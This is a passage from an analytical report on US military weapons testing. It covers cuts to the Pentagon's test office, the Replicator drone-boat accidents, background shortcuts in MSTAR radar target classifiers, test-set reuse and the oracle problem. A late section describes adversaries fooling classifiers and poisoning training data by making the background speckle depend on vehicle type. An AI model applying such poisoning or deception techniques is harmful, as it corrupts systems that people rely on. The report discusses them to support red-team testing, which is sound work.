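The office lost expertise as well as staff. Most of its outside analysts came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that also stores the Pentagon's raw test data. When the contract work stopped, the remaining staff could not access that data for about two months. Action officers told GAO that they now had to cover more programs, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that they particularly lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This matters for weapons like Excalibur because a reviewer who doesn't understand jamming is unlikely to notice that a test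 has too little of it. The office also lost its senior deputies, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals and could challenge a service's program managers on more equal terms.

### Weapons outside the office's view

The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Even with the shorter list, the office now has 3.8 programs per authorised civilian post, compared with 2.1 before the cuts. The office's annual report gives 173 as the total on 30 September 2025, after the removals, though Breaking Defense described it as the total before them. POGO used public lists and counted a fall from 251 to 152. Its totals may differ from the office's because the public list leaves out classified programs, or because the office added some programs by the end of September.

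Many of the 92 programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing, cancellation or a merger with another entry. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The Army's new rifle, the XM7, stayed on the list for live-fire testing but lost independent oversight of its operational tests, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The rifle may be good, but the M16's history makes a new infantry rifle an odd choice for less scrutiny.

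The law does not specifically require the office to oversee the faster "middle tier" programs, and few of them were on its oversight list in early 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to cover more of them. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the middle tier route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO made no formal recommendations, but suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee these programs.

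GAO warned of a greater risk that faults would reach troops undetected, but it did not identify a weapon in which this had happened. It is too early to expect much evidence either way, because a fault that nobody looks for is usually found only in use. The office's output for fiscal year 2025, which included 87 approved test plans, also mostly reflects the eight months before the cuts.

### Congress's response and the missing reports

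Congress responded with Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. It also calls for funding for outside research centres. Warren and Norcross argued that GAO's findings show the Pentagon is not meeting these requirements. But the passage they quote sets no minimum, so the Pentagon can argue that a small budget is enough. For fiscal year 2027 it proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft. Congress had also asked for a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not submitted it by May 2026.

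On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. Amy Henninger, the office's new director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cited Bloomberg. Readers now need a military access card to use the official collection. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified details into profiles of American weaknesses.

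This concern is reasonable in principle, since language models make it much quicker to search thousands of pages for patterns. But removing reports that have been public for years does little to keep them from a foreign government, which has probably already copied them. Restricting future reports would protect more, but the law requires an unclassified version with no limits on distribution, and the office can put sensitive findings in a classified version.

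The Pentagon has kept the annual report off its website before, though printed copies were still available, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Tom Christie, who directed the office from 2001 to 2005, recalled the thinking as "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie wanted the reports back online so that the public could hold weapons programs to account. Under President Biden, the Pentagon also planned to restrict the reports but dropped the plan after public criticism.

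Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports, reverse the staff cuts and explain the evidence behind both decisions by 26 August. Terrill, writing five days after that deadline, mentioned no reply.

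## Navy drone boats: fast buying of autonomous systems

When Hegseth cut the test office in May 2025, the Pentagon was three months from the deadline of Replicator, a project to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. In the Navy's boat trials that spring and summer, more than a dozen boats stopped responding to commands, one capsized the boat towing it, and another ran over a rival company's boat. Most of the reported causes are familiar from older weapons, and only one reported fault seems to involve a learned function.

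### A deadline before a product

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. She wanted "multiple thousands" of "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose) within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's advantage in the number of ships and missiles. They would cost about $1 billion over two years. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) explained that she set the goal publicly before choosing any systems, and kept the plan quiet until then so that nobody in the Pentagon could weaken it. A small team had first roughly checked that the services' budgets already contained enough promising systems.

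Replicator had no budget line of its own, and much of its early money came from other programs that were spending more slowly than planned. The services bought the systems, while the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, coordinated the work. Some purchases expanded production of existing weapons, such as the Switchblade 600, a drone that circles before diving on its target. The Pentagon sought the boats and the software to coordinate them through "commercial solutions openings", in which it describes a problem and invites companies to propose products.

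The Pentagon also saved time by running approvals in parallel. Officials decided in one secure call whether a weapon met a military need, instead of passing a memo through three offices. Hicks said in 2024 that this was not concurrency: "this isn't building fighter jets before the design is done". Her distinction is fair for paperwork, since approvals can move faster without any loss of testing. But people familiar with Replicator told The Wall Street Journal that three of the dozen or so systems were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them. They also said the Defense Innovation Unit had not rigorously tested boats and software before buying them.

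Hicks and Sherman took encouragement from the MRAP, an armoured vehicle that the Pentagon rushed to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Casualties among its passengers were about 75 per cent lower than in Humvees. The Pentagon produced, tested and fielded the MRAP at the same time, and GAO judged the approach successful, noting that the program relied only on proven technologies. Replicator's boats were supposed to coordinate with one another without human control, a capability nobody had yet proven, so the MRAP is a weak precedent for them.

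### The trials of May, June and July 2025

Most of the Navy's drone boats were GARCs, 16-foot craft from BlackSea Technologies. By August 2025 the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of the boats a month, according to Reuters. Saronic made a competing boat, the Corsair. Anduril and L3Harris each supplied software that steered the boats and let operators command them.

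In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen were affected. The drifting boats endangered other vessels in the exercise, though stopping may be the safest response when a single boat rejects its inputs. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats ashore at 9 the next morning.

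The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a routine follow-up report, four sailors complained of continuing security and safety violations and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration.

The next accident happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, California, and lasted three minutes. The fullest account is in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). Support vessels were towing GARCs out to sea. Crews had put the engines in neutral and switched off the autonomy software, which was supposed to stay off until the boats were well clear of the harbour. A GARC running L3Harris software suddenly switched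 into autonomous mode, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object. It was tied to a towboat, presumably at a much shorter distance, so it could not get far enough away however it moved. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized and threw the captain into the water. The GARC then turned towards the overturned boat, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered his vessel between them.

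Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy mentioned only an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on", and a spokesperson did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had caused the command. Manson called it a "fat-finger mistake", but the design made it dangerous because one wrong message could unlock the boat's autonomous mode and the towboat's captain had no way to take control of the boat.

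The Navy halted the exercise for a safety review and added new procedures. Engineers fitted a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Rival companies also began sharing safety lessons.

One boat stalled during another test off California in July. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side and vaulted over the deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat as a Corsair and the other as a GARC. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this collision and the June accident involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside companies.

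The Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. Reuters did not report whose software the July boats were running, so the pause is weak evidence about who was at fault. The Navy office that bought the boats also came under review, and the new deputy secretary of defense, Steven Feinberg, questioned whether some of its purchases were worth the money.

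### The argument for failing early

Anduril answered its critics in a blog post that admitted "we do fail … a lot". According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said its engineers ran thousands of tests a year, and it compared the failures to a SpaceX Starship exploding on launch. It said such exercises are meant to reveal problems like the fault that stranded the boats in May, which was fixed before testing resumed. Aditi Kumar, who helped run Replicator at the Defense Innovation Unit, made a similar case in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). "They're blowing up some boats," she said. "But that's what testing is". Hart, who is writing a book with the technology chief of the software company Palantir, argued that testing to failure helped the United States build better weapons faster than the Soviet Union.

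The principle is sound, and GAO has long criticised managers for avoiding tests they might fail. Replicator offers a good example of the method. In exercises, an Army brigade commander found its drones to be among his most lethal weapons, according to T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator's first phase. The commander's staff then spent about an hour telling Allen's office, which could order repairs, which faults found by ordinary users still needed fixing.

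A test failure is less useful if it comes after the decision it should have informed. BlackSea was already building GARCs in quantity during the trials, and the Pentagon discovered only after buying them that they lacked the range for Pacific operations, according to DroneXL (2025). If a factory builds 30 boats a month and engineers need three months to find and fix a fault, another 90 boats will need the repair. The boats' short range, like the limit in the B-1B's receiver, was a hardware problem that a software update could not fix. The L3Harris contract is a better example of failing early, because officials stopped the work after a bad result.

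The Altius, an Anduril drone that the Pentagon also chose for Replicator, shows how little a test can affect a purchase. In November 2025 one fell 8,000 feet to the ground in an Air Force test in Florida, and a second crashed soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the test. The result came too late to affect the order, which officials had presumably prepared long before, though two crashes would not necessarily have been a reason to cancel it. Anduril had also described the Altius as ready for battle, which is hard to reconcile with the defence that failures were still expected at this stage.

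Who sees the results also matters. The public learned from journalists about the sailors' warning months after it was given, and about the July collision weeks after it happened. Members of Congress complained that they struggled to get information about Replicator. Hicks had a good reason for secrecy, since China was watching the project closely, but secrecy makes independent review inside the government more important. Kumar said the Pentagon's research and engineering office led the work on testing. That office exists to develop technology, so it is a less independent judge than the test office.

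Anduril called its failures a "tiny fraction" of its tests, but the fraction depends on what it counts as a test. If a company ran 4,900 laboratory tests with a 1 per cent failure rate and 100 full trials at sea with a 30 per cent failure rate, its overall failure rate would be only 1.6 per cent (79 out of 5,000), which would obscure the high failure rate at sea. SLAM-ER's large test total had the same weakness.

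Repairs also need testing. Anduril said it fixed a launch fault in one Altius trial and the drone flew successfully two days later. If a fault spoils one launch in five, the next launch has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding even without a repair. Engineers would need 14 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate had fallen below one in five (0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04). They would need fewer if they could reproduce the fault on demand and show that the repair prevented it.

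### Familiar causes and one new one

| Cause | Older cases | Did it recur in the boats? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic schedule | THAAD, DarkStar | Yes. Hicks set the deadline before choosing the systems |
| Production before testing | B-1B | Yes for the GARC's hull, less clearly for the software |
| Arranged tests | SLAM-ER | Apparently not. The trials were hard enough for the boats to fail |
| Missing jammers and decoys | Excalibur, homeland missile defence | Unclear. Press accounts of the three trials don't mention jamming |
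| Untested links between systems | Hue City, Vicksburg | Yes. Onboard systems and outside software failed to communicate |
| Neglected operators | Vincennes, Patriot | Yes. One mistaken message released a boat that the towboat's captain couldn't control |
| Weak independent review | Patriot | Partly. Sailors reported the danger, but the buyers oversaw the testing |

The closest match is in the links between systems. After the June accident, L3Harris said its software had demonstrated that it could control craft and equipment from different manufacturers. That may well be true, and the cruisers' data-sharing network also worked well on its own, but neither shows that a particular combination of hull, software and operator will work when used.

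Replicator matches THAAD less closely on schedule. THAAD's managers cut ground tests to meet their deadline, while Replicator's software testers ran trials of increasing complexity, as GAO recommends. Still, Manson wrote that pressure was building in June 2025, with less than two months left before Replicator's deadline.

None of the three accidents required machine learning. The May fault seems to have been in the software's configuration, the June boat was following a distance rule after a mistaken command, and the July collision involved communication between programs. A fourth boat went adrift because its steering failed. Testers could have looked for all of these problems with methods the Navy already used in the 1990s.

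Target recognition may be the exception. DroneXL, summarising the Journal, reported that target-recognition software on the boats failed during drills, and Asia Times mentioned misidentified objects. Such software is usually a model trained on data. A camera on a 16-foot boat films through spray and glare from just above the water, so a distribution shift is a plausible cause. But a dirty lens or a badly mounted camera could produce the same errors, and nobody has published enough detail to tell which it was.

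Engineers would also have to check the repair differently. They can test the new button by sending the June command again and seeing whether the boat stays locked. A recognition program may get one ship right and the next one wrong, so they have to measure its error rate. If retraining had cut that rate from 10 to 5 per cent, they would need about 430 independent sightings with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the improvement. Three boats circling the same two targets for an afternoon would produce many images but far fewer independent sightings.

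### After the deadline

Replicator missed its target. The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of systems by about the deadline, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Allen said thousands more were on contract when he left in mid-2025. Faulty technology was probably only part of the reason for the miss, since Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. Hicks and Sherman, who had left the government by then, wrote that the Pentagon might since have reached the goal, but that they didn't know.

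In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body under Special Operations Command. The group's 2026 budget was $225.9 million, but the Pentagon soon had much larger plans, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard in March that the group would lead work on small uncrewed boats and larger attack drones, while a separate effort called Drone Dominance would focus on small drones that pilots fly by video. A third body took over Replicator's second phase, which covers defence against drones, and announced its first purchase in January 2026.

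A few days before the hearing, American forces fired a one-way attack drone in combat for the first time, against Iran. The drone, Lucas, is a reverse-engineered design. Its use shows that troops can launch it in war, but gives little evidence of whether uncrewed boats can work together. In mid-2025, according to Manson, Replicator's creators were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

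There is little public evidence about how the Pentagon tests these newer systems. The commander of US forces in the Pacific said in December 2025 that his command was running live exercises with Replicator "in secure spaces where we can do our maximum learning". In July 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general began examining whether the chosen systems met that command's needs, including at long range and in bad weather. That investigation was still under way in January 2026, five months after the deadline for delivering the systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

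## The MSTAR radar images: reusing one test set

The reported failures of the drone boats' target-recognition software remain unexplained. Researchers have had three decades to study a simpler case, a collection of American radar images called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Classifiers now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 per cent of the images in its usual test. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the vehicles and trained a network on what remained around the edges, and the network still identified the vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time.

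### Ten vehicles on flat grass

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture from the echoes an aircraft receives as it flies past a scene. It works by day or night and in any weather. A metal vehicle appears bright, with a dark shadow behind it where the beam could not reach. The ground around it appears as grey speckle, which engineers call clutter.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and DARPA collected the images between 1995 and 1997, according to *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The ten vehicles are two tanks, four armoured carriers, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Airborne radar imaged them from all sides and at several depression angles (the radar beam's angle below horizontal). *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) lists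 angles of 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees.

The collectors parked the vehicles on open grassland, and each one is in the centre of its image. They knew which vehicle was where, so the labels are certain, which is seldom true in war. But the images vary little. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the public images come from a single location, and *SAIPAS* (2025) notes that all the images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different directions.

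In the usual test, researchers train a classifier on images taken at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Shaya's version has 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. The two-degree difference changes very little. For example, a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a radar shadow about 8.2 metres long at 17 degrees and 9.3 metres at 15.

A March 2004 bibliography (AFRL 2004) lists at least 27 papers on the data by authors whose names begin with A, B or C. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of recent studies of radar target recognition still relied on MSTAR. The data set is free and well documented, and collecting new radar images of foreign tanks from the air is expensive.

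### Recognising the ground

Schumacher and two co-authors, whose work Shaya summarises, gave the first warnings in 2004 and 2005. They showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that the training and test images shared. They also compared the results with a British set of images of the same types of vehicle, in which the targets were off-centre and the shadows less sharp, and warned that MSTAR scores might not hold in real conditions.

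In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it got more than 40 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Belloni and colleagues took a network trained on whole images and removed parts of the test images. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent without the clutter, and to 27 per cent without the vehicle. The clutter therefore seemed to matter almost as much as the vehicle, though this test may exaggerate its importance because images with parts removed are unlike any the network was trained on.

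Shaya avoided that problem by masking the training and test images in the same way. One network was trained and tested on only the outer 16 pixels of each 128-pixel image, with the central 96 by 96 pixels set to zero, and it scored 73.3 per cent. The tips of some shadows may reach into this frame, so the ground may not account for the whole score. A second network was given only a square containing the vehicle and scored 98.5 per cent, against 99.1 per cent for the whole image. The vehicle is therefore enough for an excellent score, but a classifier can also identify most images correctly without it, and a buyer can't tell from the usual test score which kind of classifier they have.

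Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, tried to measure how much each region contributes when the network sees the whole image. They used the Shapley value, which is the average amount a region adds to the score for the correct vehicle across every order in which the regions could be added. Suppose the score is 0 with neither region, 6 with clutter alone, 8 with the vehicle alone and 10 with both. Clutter adds 6 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 4. The vehicle adds 8 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 6. Clutter therefore contributes 4 of the 10 points, or 40 per cent. Across eight real networks, clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, though only by a fraction of a percentage point.

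Li and colleagues traced part of the problem to the signal-to-clutter ratio:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(m_v / m_c)

where m_v is the average brightness of the vehicle's pixels and m_c that of the clutter. A vehicle four times as bright as the ground has a ratio of about 12 decibels. In MSTAR the ratio differs between vehicle types but is similar in the training and test images, so it helps to identify the type. The height, density and wetness of the grass can all affect it. When the researchers varied the clutter's brightness at random to remove this clue, the networks used clutter less, but those with many adjustable parameters still picked up its texture. Nobody outside the program can fully explain why the backgrounds differ, because the relevant details of the collection are not public.

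Image processing can create a similar clue. Geng and colleagues noticed that in one set of ready-made MSTAR images, the ground looked much brighter around an armoured scout car than around a howitzer. Their network scored 97.2 per cent on those images, but 65.3 per cent on test images they had made from the raw data with balanced contrast. Training on balanced images from the start gave 88.5 per cent, which was probably closer to what the network could learn from the vehicles.

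Geng and colleagues also cut the vehicles out and placed them on other backgrounds. According to Shaya, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent when only the test backgrounds changed. Training on varied backgrounds made the network much more robust. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) describes a different kind of model that relied mostly on the vehicles in eight MSTAR classes and made little use of the ground, so the shortcut is not inevitable.

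### Newer collections

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings, at depression angles from 15 to 60 degrees, and the vehicles are not always centred. Shaya repeated the masking experiments on ATRNet-STAR. In each row of the table, the network was trained and tested on the same kind of input.

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
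|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

ATRNet-STAR's random split put 70 per cent of the images in the training set and the rest in the test set. The collection contains many pictures of the same vehicle in the same place from neighbouring directions, so the training set probably included near-copies of test images. More varied data did not remove the shortcut, because the test images still came from the same scenes as the training images.

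For the last column, the network was trained on scenes of sandstone and bare soil and tested on scenes of factories, city streets and woodland. Its accuracy was 96.8 per cent on unseen images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent on the new scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy on the new scenes by 8 points, so the background had been misleading the network. Even the vehicle-only network got fewer than a third right. Buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle or add reflections over it, so ignoring the ground would solve only part of the problem.

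Training on more radar data did not help either. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the ordinary network on whole images but scored 4 to 6 points higher on the background alone. On whole images of new scenes, it scored only 16.8 per cent.

Photograph-style images can pose the same difficulty. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) introduced synthetic pictures of four kinds of car and truck in four settings, with test backgrounds that mislead the classifier. Most standard methods for keeping a classifier from relying on such cues failed almost completely. The methods that did well separated the vehicle from its background.

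### Two different faults

MSTAR has two faults that need different remedies. Its test images resemble its training images too closely, which would mislead even a researcher who used them only once. Researchers have also tested on the same images many times and reported their best results, which would inflate scores even if the images matched the battlefield perfectly.

The size of that inflation depends on chance. Suppose 100 teams each build a classifier with a true accuracy of 90 per cent and test it on the same 1,000 images. Each score has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or 0.95 percentage points. If the classifiers make independent errors, the expected best score is approximately

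E[best] ≈ θ + z_m √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Here θ is the true accuracy, n is the number of images, and z_m is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.51 for 100 draws. The expected best score is therefore about 90 + 2.51 × 0.95, or 92.4 per cent. A single classifier has less than a 2 per cent chance of scoring 92 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 83 per cent. On 1,000 fresh images, the winner's expected score would be 90 per cent. SLAM-ER's managers arranged their test, but scores can be inflated in this way without any such arrangement if people remember only the best result.

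Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) worked through similar cases in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*. With 1,000 classifiers and 1,000 images, the expected best score is 92.9 per cent. Increasing the number of images to 10,000 lowers it to 91.0 per cent. Real classifiers often share training data and designs, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and their best score is inflated less. With 1,000 classifiers and 3,000 images, a realistic amount of overlap in their mistakes lowers the expected best score from 91.7 to 91.4 per cent.

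Choosing by highest score also hides progress. In the same example with independent errors, a new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.1 per cent would have only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the expected winning score of 91.7. An agency that bought the classifier with the highest score would usually pass over the better one.

This effect is small for MSTAR. If 100 independent classifiers were all truly 99 per cent accurate, the best score on 3,203 images would be about 99.4 per cent. That difference is enough to scramble the order of the leading methods, but it is tiny compared with the 74-point drop on ATRNet-STAR when the scene changed. The formula leaves out the risk from researchers adjusting their methods after seeing their scores and testing again. Repeated adjustment can fit a classifier to the quirks of particular test images. On MSTAR it can also make the first fault worse,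 because some adjustments raise the score by making better use of the ground.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The best-known attempt to measure the damage from reuse concerned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid online workers to check the labels, and selected 10,000 images.

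Every classifier did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. This could have been the result of years of tuning to the old test, or the new pictures might have been harder. To separate the two explanations, Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three parts:

A_old − A_new = (A_old − A_P) + (A_P − A_P′) + (A_P′ − A_new)

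A_old and A_new are the scores on the old and new test sets. A_P and A_P′ are the true accuracies on the two sources of photographs those sets came from. The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test, the second is distribution shift, and the third is chance, which is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images.

Nobody could measure the first two brackets directly, so Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers. If tuning to the old test had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers had the most previous results to learn from. But the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. They concluded that the drop came mainly from slightly harder images. When they chose the easiest of their candidate photographs, the scores returned almost to their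 original level.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then found, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, that part of the shift was an unintended result of how the new test was built. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the old images by counting how often workers agreed that a picture fitted its label. Engstrom's team measured this agreement again and corrected for a statistical bias in the matching, which left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. That leaves even less for reuse to explain, and it shows how hard it is to build a second test of equal difficulty.

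These results are reassuring about ImageNet, but they apply only partly to military tests, because ImageNet has far more images and categories than MSTAR, and having many categories seems to slow overfitting to a test. The results still suggest that a buyer with a limited budget should worry first about whether the test images resemble those from the place where soldiers will use the classifier.

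### Sealed tests and limited queries

Anyone can download the correct answers to the MSTAR test. According to Geng and colleagues, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf called in 2021 for a new collection whose labels researchers could not see. In a sealed test like this, developers hand over a finished classifier and an independent team runs it on hidden images. If the developers get only one attempt, they cannot adjust the classifier to the result.

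Even when a test set is sealed, the top score among many entrants is partly luck. In one online contest, 3,558 teams submitted predictions for 13,840 hidden cases. The winner scored 91.16 per cent, but Møllersen and Holsbø estimated the true accuracy of the best method at about 90.5 per cent. The simplest remedy is to keep a second sealed set and use it only on the winner. If that set had 1,000 images and the winner's true accuracy were 90 per cent, the second score would fall between about 88 and 92 per cent 95 times in 100, and it would be as likely to be too low as too high. Recht and colleagues would have liked to use a second sealed set for ImageNet, but they knew of none.

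If developers need feedback during development, the organisers can limit what each query reveals. One published method releases a new score only if it is significantly better than the team's previous one, so developers can't tune their systems to random fluctuations. Other methods adapt techniques for protecting private data, which make it hard to learn much about any single test image. A cap on submissions is cruder but easier to enforce. In the earlier example, going from 100 entries to 10 would lower the expected best score from 92.4 to about 91.4 per cent.

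None of this would fix the first fault, because a sealed set of MSTAR images from the same field would produce the same misleading 99 per cent. Testers need images from other places, dates and angles, and FAST-Vehicle partly meets that need. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) describes it as a set of nine vehicle types that a Chinese university imaged in March and July 2022. Researchers can train on images taken at 26 degrees and test on those taken at 31, 37 and 45, or train and test on different dates. Shaya also recommends publishing background-only and vehicle-only scores beside every headline figure, which takes only two extra training runs per experiment.

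### The Air Force's missile recogniser

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental recogniser that had failed outside its original conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it first processed data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On that data it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but Simpson said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time."

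The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so this test cannot show how much the angle mattered. Shaya isolated the effect of angle better in experiments on ATRNet-STAR, training networks at some depression angles and testing them at others, always with the same amount of training data. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Adding training angles helped only if they were closer to the test angle. A large change of angle could therefore account for a failure as bad as the Air Force's, though the sensor may have contributed.

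Simpson worried more about the false confidence than about the errors. Users often rely on confidence scores to decide which outputs a person should check. Suppose the recogniser labels 1,000 objects, each with 90 per cent confidence, and gets 250 right. A rule that sends every label below 80 per cent to an analyst would catch none of the 750 errors. The high stated confidence would also encourage automation bias in anyone inclined to trust the machine.

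A standard classifier has to divide its confidence among the categories it was trained on, which usually don't include "none of these". Shaya tested a related problem by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both the old and the new angle, and of ten other types at only the old one. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified 9 per cent of the new-angle images of those ten types and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the 30. A network trained without any new-angle images got 22.4 per cent of them right. The first network did worse because it had learned to associate the new angle with the 30 types.

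One partial remedy doesn't depend on the classifier's own confidence. The aircraft's software normally has the angle from which an image was taken. It can compare that angle with the closest one in the training images of each candidate vehicle, and refer the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This would not catch an unfamiliar background or a new kind of camouflage.

Simpson blamed the training data instead of the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that too much data from one vantage point makes a recogniser brittle. A car company can collect more pictures of pedestrians from every side, but an air force has few ways to photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from a new angle. Developers often fill the gap with synthetic images, which they then need to check against real ones.

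### Deceiving a classifier on purpose

Nobody in the examples so far was trying to fool the classifier. An enemy can alter a vehicle or its surroundings so that the software mislabels it, even if a person would not be deceived. This is a countermeasure, like the decoys that imitate warheads. A deception that works from one direction may fail from another, so SAIPAS simulated deceptions meant to work from many directions. It used MSTAR because the dataset shows each vehicle from all sides. Success in such a simulation is evidence that the classifier has a weakness, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen with a real radar in the field.

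An enemy who can reach the training data could also deliberately add the kind of shortcut that MSTAR already contained by accident. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* describes doing this by tampering with MSTAR's background speckle so that it depends on the vehicle type. An ordinary test set drawn from the same corrupted data would not expose the tampering.

Average accuracy on randomly chosen images is a poor measure of either threat, because an opponent chooses deliberately. If one alteration fools the classifier, the enemy can copy it onto 300 vehicles. Testers can look for such weaknesses by giving a separate team time and equipment to deceive the classifier and recording the classifier's worst result. After developers repair a weakness, the team has to try new methods, because a classifier retrained on the old tricks may recognise only those.

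## Project Maven and the X-62A jet: specifying and judging learned behaviour

The people who collected the MSTAR images had parked the vehicles themselves, so they could mark every answer right or wrong. Testers of military software often can't do this. An analyst studying a satellite picture of a battlefield may not know whether a dark shape is a tank, and nobody can say which turn is correct in a dogfight. Two American projects have faced this problem. Project Maven uses learned functions to find targets in images, and the X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that learned software has flown in mock combat.

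### Programs without an answer key

Every test depends on a test oracle, a way to determine whether an output is correct. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that testers usually assumed an oracle was available. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists, or if using one would take an impractical amount of work. Lecture slides by COINSE, a software engineering research group, give the simplest case, a program written to answer a question that nobody has solved. Testers can't check its output against a known answer, because the program was written to find that answer.

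Weyuker also noticed that testers can often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. A program that predicts a missile will reach its target in minus four seconds has a fault, whatever the true flight time. Such a check is a partial oracle, because it catches some errors and misses others. A 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, sorted oracles by source. Some come from a written specification, some from other evidence, such as an older version of the program, and some from general expectations, such as that software should not crash. Where none of these is available, a person has to judge the output.

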